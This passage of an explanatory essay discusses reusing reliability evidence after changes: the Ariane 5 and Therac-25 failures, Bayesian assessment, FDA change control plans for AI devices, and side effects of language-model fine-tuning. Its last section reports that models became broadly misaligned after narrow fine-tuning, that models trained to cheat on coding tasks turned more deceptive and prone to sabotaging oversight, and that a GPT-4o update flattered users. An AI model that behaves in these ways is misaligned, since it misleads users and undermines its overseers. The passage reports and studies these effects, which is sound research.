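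A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault. But the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the system's specification, so nobody ran that test. In tests of the complete flight control system, engineers used a simulation in place of the real units, partly because they considered the equipment already fully qualified. The board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

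More Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the problem, because the variable could not reach the limit on that rocket. The operating record was accurate, but it did not cover the higher horizontal speeds that Ariane 5 reached early in flight.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), used software from earlier models without some of the hardware that had protected patients from the software's faults. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal.

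AECL developed the Therac-25's software from that of the Therac-6 and borrowed routines from the Therac-20. In both earlier machines, the computer only added convenience to hardware that could work without it. The Therac-20 also had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. AECL did not duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

A clinic in Tyler, Texas, treated more than 500 patients with the machine over two years without a serious accident. Then, in March 1986, an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to the code for an electron beam. The patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads (a unit of radiation dose) in less than a second, instead of the prescribed 180. When the same operator made the same correction three weeks later, a second patient received an overdose, and both patients later died.

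The clinic's physicist found that the fault appeared only when the operator edited the prescription quickly. The operator had become faster with practice, which changed the clinic's operational profile and made the fault more likely, even though nobody had changed the machine.

The Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, it sometimes blew fuses and tripped breakers three times a week when new students were using it. A physicist there eventually traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions. The hardware kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance. A count of injuries on the Therac-20 would have shown none, even though its software was dangerous without that hardware. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system, not of the software itself. Thirty years later, Leveson notes in *The Therac-25*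 that software often controls the hardware backups manufacturers still use.

AECL also overestimated an improvement. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, it modified the machines in September 1985 and told users its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude". In December a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed burns after treatment. The hospital staff did not suspect an overdose, partly because they had read that figure.

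### When doubt outweighs the record

To use an old record, an assessor has to estimate how likely it is that the change made the product worse, and by how much. Suppose the old version fails once in 10,000 demands, and its record is long enough to leave no doubt about this. The assessor thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the new version is equally good and a 10 per cent chance that it fails once in 100 demands. The expected probability of failure is:

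0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109

The expected figure is about eleven times the old one, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the change. A better record for the old version would hardly lower it, because the expected figure would still be 0.001 even if a successful change produced a version that never failed.

Testing the new version helps much more. A good version has a 95 per cent chance of handling 500 demands without failing (0.9999⁵⁰⁰), while a bad one has a 0.66 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰). After 500 failure-free demands, the probability that the version is bad drops from 10 per cent to 0.08 per cent, and the expected failure probability to about 0.000108. Without any prior belief, the assessor would need 30,000 failure-free demands to show with 95 per cent confidence that the version fails no more than once in 10,000.

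The saving depends on the assumption that a bad version fails often, because a moderate deterioration is harder to rule out than a severe one. If a bad version instead fails once in 1,000 demands, the expected failure probability starts lower, at 0.00019, but 500 successful demands reduce it only to 0.00016. Reaching 0.000108 would take about 2,800 successful demands.

### The limits of testing

Some reliability requirements are too strict to verify by testing. Civil aviation requires some equipment to fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that this requirement prompted their earlier work on the problem. Demonstrating that failure rate with 95 per cent confidence would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years with 1,000 units running continuously.

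Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that requirements for ultrahigh dependability often lay near or beyond the limit of what engineers could then achieve. Butler and Finelli argued the same year that it is infeasible to demonstrate such reliability for life-critical software. Ladkin and Littlewood call the two papers "canonical".

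Prior beliefs matter because a failure-free record predicts little by itself. If an assessor starts out treating every failure rate as equally plausible, then after *t* hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After a year without failure, the chance of surviving another year is therefore 50 per cent, and the chance is at least 99 per cent only for periods of up to about 3.7 days.

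To claim more, the assessor needs other evidence, such as how engineers developed the software or how its predecessor performed. Turning such evidence into a failure rate is difficult. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes guidance that methods for predicting reliability from development data "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". It also notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4 but acknowledges that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

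### Assuming the worst

Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a *prior*, which gives a probability for every failure rate the software might have. Few assessors can justify a prior in such detail. *Conservative Bayesian inference* lets them state only what they can defend, such as 90 per cent confidence that the software fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. The calculation then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the worst result.

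Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, review the method. For a statement of this kind, the worst prior contains only two values. If the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the failure probability is at most *y*, it puts 90 per cent of the probability at *y* and 10 per cent at a higher value, *z*. After *n* failure-free demands, the expected failure probability is at most:

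[0.9*y*(1 − *y*)^*n* + 0.1*z*(1 − *z*)^*n*] / [0.9(1 − *y*)^*n* + 0.1(1 − *z*)^*n*]

The method uses the value of *z* that makes this largest. Software that fails constantly would almost certainly fail during testing, and software only slightly worse than *y* would add little risk, so the worst value lies in between. For *y* = 0.0001 and 500 tests, it is about one failure in 460 demands.

The table shows the expected failures per million demands when the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the new version matches the old version's rate of 100.

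| Failure-free demands | Bad version fails 1 in 100 | Bad version fails 1 in 1,000 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,090 | 190 | 100,090 |
| 500 | 108 | 160 | 179 |
| 3,000 | 100 | 107 | 113 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 104 |

Before testing, the worst case is a version that fails every time, and a few hundred demands are enough to rule that out. But no amount of testing can bring the worst case below 100, because the assessor has not said how likely the software is to be better than that.

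These calculations treat failures on different demands as independent. A later paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), argues that the method does not need this assumption.

### Replacing a system with a better one

Littlewood and colleagues extended the method to two systems, an old one and a replacement that the assessor thinks is better. The assessor states some beliefs about the old system and a confidence *c* that the new one is no worse. The paper notes that regulators already rely on informal versions of the claim that a new system is no worse, including the FDA's substantial equivalence and a French rule that a change to a railway must leave it at least as safe as before.

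If the assessor knows that the old system's failure probability is exactly *p*, the new system's expected failure probability before testing is at most 1 − (1 − *p*)*c*. With *p* = 0.0001 and *c* = 0.9, this gives the 100,090 failures per million in the table. Even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse (*c* = 1), the bound only falls to *p*, so that claim alone doesn't justify crediting the new system with any improvement.

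Usually the assessor knows only that the old system is probably better than some limit. In one example, the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the old system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and 90 per cent confident that the new system is no worse. After 10,000 failure-free tests of the new system, its worst-case probability of failure per demand is still 0.001. If the assessor also thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the old system has no faults, that probability drops to 0.000037. This is because the new system might then be faultless too, and each successful test makes that more likely.

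That belief is hard to justify. It may be reasonable for a simple protection system with mathematically verified code, but much less so for an operating system. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses experience with similar earlier systems to estimate the chance that a new one has no faults. Littlewood and colleagues still regard the best way to estimate that chance as an open question.

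The old record is most useful when it supports a complete distribution of the old system's possible failure rates. In one example, the old system fails about once in 1,000 demands on average. If the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, 100,000 failure-free tests support an average failure probability of 0.0000263 per demand for the new system. The usual calculation, with no prior beliefs and 99 per cent confidence, would need about 175,000 tests to support the same figure. If the assessor is only 90 per cent confident that the new system is no worse, 100,000 tests support a figure of 0.000114, for which the usual calculation needs about 40,400. The comparison is rough, because the usual calculation gives a confidence limit rather than an average, but it shows that a modest doubt about the change can cancel the whole reduction in testing.

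Littlewood and colleagues also warn against reusing the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one, which can look cautious when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In the same example, this gives about 0.0000089 after 100,000 failure-free tests, roughly a third of the worst-case figure. That is too optimistic because it ignores the possibility that the new system is mediocre where the old one might have been terrible. A mediocre system is more likely than a terrible one to pass the tests, so passing them rules out less than the reused prior implies.

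The hardest number to justify is *c*. Littlewood and colleagues know of no practitioner who has stated a value for it. For a bug fix, they suggest 50 per cent as a cautious choice, since programmers are more likely to improve a program than to make it worse. In the worked example, lowering *c* from 90 to 50 per cent raises the worst-case figure after 500 tests from 0.00018 to 0.00066, which is more than six times the old system's failure probability.

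### The same software in a new environment

The same mathematics applies when the software stays the same but its environment changes. The assessor then needs confidence that the new environment is no more demanding than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues cite the Ariane 5 guidance software as a case where this belief was wrong.

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) considers changes to the system, its environment or both. It suggests that IEC 61508 may be too strict in rejecting experience with a slightly different version or use. Small changes can drastically reduce reliability but rarely do, so the old experience is still relevant. However, the paper gives credit for that experience only when an assessor can justify specific beliefs about the change.

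One of their examples concerns a self-driving car that a company has tested in City A and wants to use in City B. It wants 95 per cent confidence that the car causes no more than one fatal accident per 100 million miles, about the rate for human drivers in the US. The company starts with these beliefs:

- In each city, there is a 90 per cent chance that the car causes no more than one fatal accident per 10 billion miles.
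- There is a 95 per cent chance that City B is no more dangerous for the car than City A.
- Hardware faults alone will cause at least one fatal accident per 10¹⁵ miles.

Their formula gives the distance the car must then cover in City B:

| Miles in City A without a fatal accident | Miles needed in City B without a fatal accident |
|---|---|
| None | 76 million |
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
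| 10 billion | 112 million |
| 100 billion | 1.02 billion |

The record from City A can reduce the testing needed in City B by more than three-quarters, but beyond about 460 million miles, each further mile in City A increases the distance needed in City B. This happens because the company sees a 5 per cent chance that the car does worse in City B, and has not ruled out a car that is almost perfect in City A but just misses the target in City B. A longer perfect record in City A makes that possibility more likely relative to a car that is merely very good in both cities.

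Few people would accept that more safe driving in one city makes a car more suspect in another, probably because they believe that a car with an almost perfect record in City A is unlikely to do much worse in City B. The company did not state this belief, but it can add it to the calculation if it has evidence for it. It should not take the belief for granted, since the Ariane guidance software worked on one rocket and failed on the first flight of the next.

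If the company is only 80 per cent sure that City B is no more dangerous than City A, the formula also gives no saving, however far the car has driven in City A.

The strength of the claim that a new system is an improvement depends on the evidence behind it. Better development methods make new systems likely to be improvements in general, but any one of them may turn out unusually poor. For a bug fix, Salako and colleagues would base confidence in the new version on how often similar fixes have made software less reliable.

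Stress testing can support a stronger claim. Suppose a system fails on 1 in 1,000 difficult demands and 1 in 100,000 routine ones. If half the demands in testing are difficult, it fails about 505 times per million demands. If only 1 per cent are difficult in service, it fails about 20 times per million. An upper limit on the failure rate established under the harder conditions therefore holds in service, provided that engineers have correctly identified which demands are difficult and the system handles each kind the same way in service as in testing.

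A company can make a similar argument when it adds an independent safety monitor to an existing system. If the monitor only prevents failures, the new system fails dangerously only on demands where the old one would have failed too, so it is at least as safe whatever mix of demands it meets. Salako and colleagues still leave some room for doubt, because an added safety device occasionally makes a system less reliable. AECL made the opposite change when it left the Therac-20's protective circuits out of the Therac-25. The same software error that blew fuses on a Therac-20 in Chicago killed patients treated with the Therac-25 in Texas.

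## Approving future changes to learning software in advance

A company that sells AI software for reading X-rays may want to retrain it as it collects more images. Under the ordinary 510(k) rules, the company needs a new clearance each time the retraining could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For AI-enabled devices cleared that way in 2024, the median time from submission to clearance was 151 days, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

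In practice, *AEGIS* notes, companies generally lock the software once a regulator has authorised it. But patients, clinical practice and measuring equipment keep changing, so a locked model's accuracy can decline slowly without any single event that a hospital would have to report to the FDA.

A *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) describes the changes a company expects to make to a device and how the company will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the company can make those changes without a new submission for each, provided it follows the plan.

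### The law and the guidance

Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section, codified as *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, applies to devices of any kind. It sets two conditions for a plan in a 510(k). The device must be safe and effective without the planned changes and remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The first condition stops a company from getting an inadequate device cleared by promising to improve it later.

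The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the details for AI-enabled devices. The FDA reissued it in August 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) still treated that edition as current in June 2026. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the reissued guidance includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios, as the 2024 edition did. The recommendations are not binding, but a company that departs from a plan the FDA has authorised can break the law.

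### The three parts of a plan

**The description of modifications** lists each planned change and the performance the company expects from it. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. The company also states how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will be automatic or manual, and whether every hospital will receive the same version.

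**The modification protocol** sets out how the company will make and test each change. It covers four subjects:

- how the company will collect data and keep training data separate from test data
- which parts of the model it will retrain, and what will prompt it to do so
- which measurements and statistical tests it will use, and what results the new version must achieve
- how it will install the update, inform users and monitor the device afterwards.

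**The impact assessment** covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. Retraining a model on images from a new scanner, for example, could make it less accurate on images from the old one.

If the FDA is not satisfied with the plan, it can authorise the device without the plan. A company that wants to change an authorised plan will generally need a new submission.

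### Which changes qualify

A planned change must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA thinks it should normally stay within the indications for use as well. The agency finds most changes to the indications too difficult to assess in advance. Within those limits, a plan can cover better performance from retraining on new data, new sources of the same kind of input, a few additional inputs such as the patient's age, and improvements for a particular group of patients.

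The guidance illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices:

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Fewer false alarms, with little or no loss of sensitivity | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Software that analyses skin lesions for doctors | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet a set standard | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients themselves |
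| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Better recommendations for patients with a particular condition | The same improvement, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

The ventilator company made exactly the change it had planned, but it needs a new submission because it could not use the method the FDA had agreed to for establishing the right answer.

### Retraining an X-ray classifier

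Another example in the guidance is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The company plans to retrain it on new images to raise its sensitivity (the share of misplaced tubes it detects) and to make it work with more X-ray machines.

The FDA leaves the percentages blank, so suppose the original version detects 85 per cent of misplaced tubes. The plan requires the new version to be demonstrably better, meaning the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for its sensitivity must lie above 85 per cent. The plan also limits false alarms. Without that limit, the company could reach perfect sensitivity by flagging every X-ray, which would make the queue useless.

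The company reserves a test set that includes 400 X-rays of misplaced tubes. The developers must not train the model on these images or have access to them during development, and the images should generally come from different hospitals than the training images. Otherwise the model could score well by learning features peculiar to the images or hospitals in its training data.

If the retrained model detects 364 of the 400 misplaced tubes, its sensitivity is 91 per cent, with a confidence interval of roughly 88 to 93. It passes if it also meets the limit on false alarms. The company updates the labelling, tells users about the change and records it, but does not need to make a new submission.

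If the model detects only 352, its sensitivity is 88 per cent, with an interval of about 84 to 91. The new version is probably better than the old one, but it has missed the criterion. The company must record the failure and must not implement the change. It may test again only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as damaged image files. If it released the update anyway, the device would generally be adulterated and misbranded in law, and the FDA could seek a seizure or an injunction.

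Repeated attempts weaken this protection. Suppose a retrained model that is no better than the original has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the company tries ten such models, each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 22 per cent. Reusing the same cases also weakens the test, because developers gradually learn what scores well on them. Under the guidance, companies should explain how they will prevent this, but there is no limit on the number of attempts.

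The company also finds that it can retrain the model on the same images to detect pneumothorax, or air around the lung, with equal accuracy. Adding that function still requires a new submission, because the company's plan covers only feeding tubes.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original (specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the device correctly identifies). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The company also had to show that the new version was not appreciably worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

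### Drift across many updates

A series of updates could drift from the original, as a chain of predicates can. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous version. The original is a fixed reference, which the 510(k) process lacks.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) examines this kind of drift and warns that simple rules for approving updates do not necessarily limit how often bad updates are approved. Other rules do, but they are harder to design when the patients or the data change over time. According to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), the limits existing methods could guarantee over realistic periods were too loose to be useful. Those methods also measured a company's errors against the best available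 series of updates, which might itself be poor.

As a safeguard, the U.S. Code does not allow a device version changed under a plan to serve as a predicate. A competitor must instead compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed before those changes.

This safeguard ends when the company obtains a new 510(k) for the modified device, which can then become a predicate. In that review, the FDA looks at the device's current performance but does not intend to reconsider whether the earlier changes were adequate. Changes that the FDA never reviewed individually can therefore still enter a chain of predicates.

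### How companies have used the plans

Few AI-enabled devices have a predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for 43 of the 794 devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4 per cent). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher share for 2024 alone, with plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7 per cent).

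These counts are hard to reconcile. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a 2026 preprint, found 22 radiology devices with plans cleared in 2025. Adding the 28 from 2024 gives 50 in two years, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found over three. Incomplete records may explain part of the difference, since the preprint found discrepancies between the FDA's database and its device summaries for 9 of 34 devices. Even on the highest estimate, five out of six devices had no plan.

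Dabek and colleagues concluded that unidentified barriers were holding companies back. One possible barrier is that a company can include only the changes it foresees. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* observes that developers of innovative AI devices often cannot foresee them.

Public descriptions of the plans also vary in completeness. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 72 per cent of the plans in Dabek's study publicly described all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would be notified. In the radiology preprint, summaries averaged 5 on a completeness scale of 0 to 8. None mentioned continuous monitoring or how far performance could decline before the company would retrain the model. Companies can withhold trade secrets, so the plans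 themselves may contain this information, but a hospital could not check whether they do.

### The EU's rule on foreseen changes

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. These systems must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, and another after any "substantial modification". *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a provider can avoid the second assessment for changes it defined during the first and recorded in the technical documentation.

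The Act does not specify how precisely the provider must define those changes. A provider could describe them broadly and gain more freedom than under an American plan, but an authority would then be more likely to decide later that the description did not cover a particular update.

Medical device makers must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has its own test for significant changes. An update that the AI Act exempts from a new assessment may still need one under the device regulation. A proposed reform would add predetermined change control plans to that regulation and remove much of this conflict.

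### Testing the whole output

An aircraft manufacturer that changes a wing tries to show that the old evidence about the rest of the aircraft still holds. A company that retrains an X-ray classifier can't easily separate the parts that changed from the parts that didn't, because retraining can adjust every weight and so change the answer for any X-ray. Under a predetermined change control plan, the company doesn't have to separate them, because it tests the complete classifier again. It uses the old version's results only as a standard for the new version to meet.

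The FDA instead reuses its earlier judgement that certain measurements, on a certain kind of data, are enough to show that the device works for its purpose. That judgement no longer applies if the purpose changes, so the pneumothorax function needs a new review however accurate it is. The company saves the time and cost of a submission, but still has to do the testing.

If a company retrains one part of a device's software, the FDA asks how it will keep the change from affecting the device's other functions. When the software controls hardware, the company should test the hardware's behaviour too. The test data must represent the patients and equipment the device will be used with.

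This approach suits the feeding-tube software because the software can make only two kinds of mistake, missing a misplaced tube or flagging a correctly placed one. Clinicians can establish where each tube was, and the company can collect a sample of typical X-rays. Measuring both error rates on a few hundred or a few thousand cases then gives the FDA most of the information it needs.

Even on such a narrow task, an average can hide a serious decline in one group. Suppose 40 of the 400 misplaced tubes in the test are in children, and the old version detected 34 of them while the new one detects only 28. The new version can still reach 364 overall if it detects 336 of the 360 in adults. It would pass the main test while missing twice as many misplaced tubes in children as the old version. A company can guard against this only if it has thought to measure results for children separately and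 has enough cases to do so.

The reference standard, meaning the labels treated as correct, can be uncertain too. If clinicians mislabel 5 per cent of the test images, a perfect classifier will appear to be wrong on 5 per cent of them, while one that has learned to repeat the clinicians' mistakes will appear perfect. The FDA therefore asks companies how uncertain their reference standard is and whether the device is likely to make the same errors.

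Software that writes free text has no short list of possible mistakes. Two different answers to a patient's question may both be right, and a mostly correct answer may contain one dangerous sentence. The Congressional Research Service notes that generative AI devices may also invent information and perform differently from one setting to another. As of June 2026, the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, apparently none generative. In March it gave a patient-facing generative application from RecovryAI "breakthrough" status, which is meant to speed up development and review. A company writing a change control plan for a device like that would have to decide which kinds of wrong answer to count and find enough cases that might produce each one.

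## Whether a training change stays local in a language model

Unlike the X-ray classifier, which could make only two kinds of mistake, a language model answers questions on any subject, writes programs and operates other software, so no set of tests covers more than a small part of what it does. Its developer would save a lot of work after another round of training by showing which behaviours had stayed the same, much as an aircraft manufacturer can show that a new wing does not affect the rear of the fuselage.

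### Why the weights have no natural boundaries

Engineers first met this problem in much simpler systems. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Take a bank's model that predicts loan defaults from income, age and postcode. If the bank starts recording income differently and retrains the model, the model may also rely more or less on postcode, because training adjusts all the weights together to fit the same data. The maxim also covers changes to training settings and the choice of data.

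One possible remedy resembles partitioning in aircraft computers. A developer can train separate models and combine their answers, which works well if the task divides naturally. But combining answers can create a new dependency. Suppose three models vote on 100 cases and each gets a different 10 wrong. The majority is always right. If a developer then improves one model so that it misses only five cases, but another model misses the same five, the majority is wrong on those five.

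A language model has even less separation, because a typical design doesn't reserve particular weights for chemistry or for declining requests. Researchers describe a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text, as combinations of *features*, each standing for something like a topic or a tone of voice. According to a widely held theory called *superposition*, a model represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap.

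*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why even a perfect list of features would not separate the weights. All the features pass through the same narrow channel between layers, so large weights can connect two features that never occur together in the training data. Such a connection normally has no effect, but it could have one if new training made the two features occur together.

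Some researchers think this picture is too pessimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. They could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of one well-known image model, but with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100 per cent of them are easy to interpret. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Cammarata's company, Goodfire, cites another Goodfire result, in which removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in a language model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent.

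If Goodfire is right, engineers will find it easier to trace how a model produces an answer. They would still lack a partition between behaviours, because a neuron with a clear function can serve many behaviours, and changing it can affect all of them.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence that a training change doesn't always stay local comes from *fine-tuning*, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on programming answers that contained security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*, and it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

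Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on two control datasets, one of secure code and one of insecure code presented as educational material, and neither had this effect. A developer who recorded the change as "the model now writes insecure code" would have described the harmful and educational versions identically, although only the harmful one altered the model's answers on other subjects.

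In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on these sets and asked each copy 44 questions designed to bring out misaligned behaviour. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a copy trained on incorrect car advice began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

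Every set of wrong advice caused misalignment, and none of the sets of correct advice did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, so the most harmful data were also the hardest to spot by reading. Models without any safety training were affected too, so the fine-tuning did more than weaken earlier safety training. The effect also appeared when OpenAI's o3-mini was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model receives only a score for each answer.

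More realistic training had weaker effects. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, though they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Fine-tuning on text written by people caused broad misalignment only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

Estimates of the effect's size depend on how researchers measure it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misaligned answers at rates between 16.67 and 35 per cent, depending on the model and subject. But according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), measured rates change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and the usual measure can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper's benchmark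 compares each model on eight kinds of misaligned behaviour before and after fine-tuning, and pairs each harmful training set with a harmless control.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) concludes that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once. Most of this apparent recovery came from differences in the length of the training answers, and it did not hold once the researchers evened out the lengths. This is a reason to distrust precise rates, but it gives developers little reason to expect that changes stay local. If the length of the examples can influence behaviour on unrelated subjects, a complete description of a training change has to include details that most people would consider irrelevant.

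Fine-tuning on harmless data can also have side effects. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to hostile prompts. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions with no safety content raised the rate from 40.75 to 44.85 per cent. Secure code raised it to 47.85 per cent, and insecure code to only 45.40 per cent. This test measures how easily attacks succeed, whereas Betley and colleagues looked for malicious answers to general questions, so secure code could be harmful here and still look harmless in their test.

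The affected area of an update depends partly on what the model learned before it. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) shows that training a model on certain documents can link two behaviours, so that later fine-tuning on one brings out the other. A developer could test the model after the first stage, find nothing wrong, and then see an unexpected behaviour after the second. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on outdated bird names made a model behave more generally as if it were in the 19th century.

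### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. As a side effect, the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had developed several improvements separately, including better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination may have caused the sycophancy. One change added a training reward for answers that users might mark with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

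Boeing had also assessed changes to the 737 MAX one at a time, but OpenAI did evaluate the combined model before releasing it. The automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. No test required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were favourable.

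The trial with users was a weak check on this change because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used for the new reward. If training on such ratings made the model too agreeable, better ratings in the trial could reflect that fault as easily as an improvement.

OpenAI changed the model's system instructions late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release. OpenAI had expected this update to be fairly subtle, and it concluded that no release should count as small.

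### What an average score hides

A language model's average score, like the X-ray classifier's overall result, may not show what an update has broken. If the old version answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new version answers 920, the new version might have kept all 900 and gained 20, or it might have lost 80 and gained 100 others. In the second case, the update would be worse for a business whose product depended on some of those 80 answers.

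Corrections can also cause trouble. Sculley and colleagues describe systems that take another model's output as input and adapt to its errors. If the supplier corrects those errors without notice, these systems may start to fail.

Comparing the versions question by question would reveal the 80 losses, but language models often choose their words partly at random, so some apparent losses are due to chance. If a model answers each question correctly nine times in ten, then on average 9 per cent of its answers will go from right to wrong between two runs of the same version (0.9 × 0.1). The developer has to run both versions several times and check whether more answers go from right to wrong between the old version and the new one than between two runs of the old one.

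### Small changes to the weights

A developer might try to limit side effects by changing as few weights as possible. One common technique, a *low-rank adapter*, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. In the smallest kind, of rank 1, the addition consists of two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*. If a layer normally turns its input *x* into *Wx*, where *W* is a table of weights, the adapted layer produces:

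*Wx* + (*a*·*x*)*b*

*a*·*x* measures how strongly the input points in the direction *a*, and the adapter pushes the output in the direction *b* in proportion. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the adapter has 8,192 numbers to train, compared with almost 17 million in the table. But it affects every input with some component along *a*, whatever the subject. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reviews earlier experiments that produced emergent misalignment with a single adapter of this kind.

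Direct editing can have large effects too. Franzen (2026), in *Like gene editing for neural networks*, reports that MIT researchers had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra inspect a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and rewrite some of its weights. Astra changed about 130,000 of the 800 million weights (about 0.016 per cent). The model's score rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent on MATH-500, a mathematics test, and from 21.0 to 62.3 per cent on a test of following instructions.

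Both scores rose mainly because the edit stopped the model from repeating itself until it ran out of space, which the original model did on 93 per cent of the mathematics problems. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) notes that the unedited model scores 44 to 52 per cent when its long-form "thinking" mode is off, as it is by default. On Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely gets stuck repeating itself, Astra's edits raised the mathematics score only from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent.

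So the edit removed a fault and probably added little mathematical ability. Changing the thinking-mode setting, without changing any weights, improved the score about as much as Astra's edit did.

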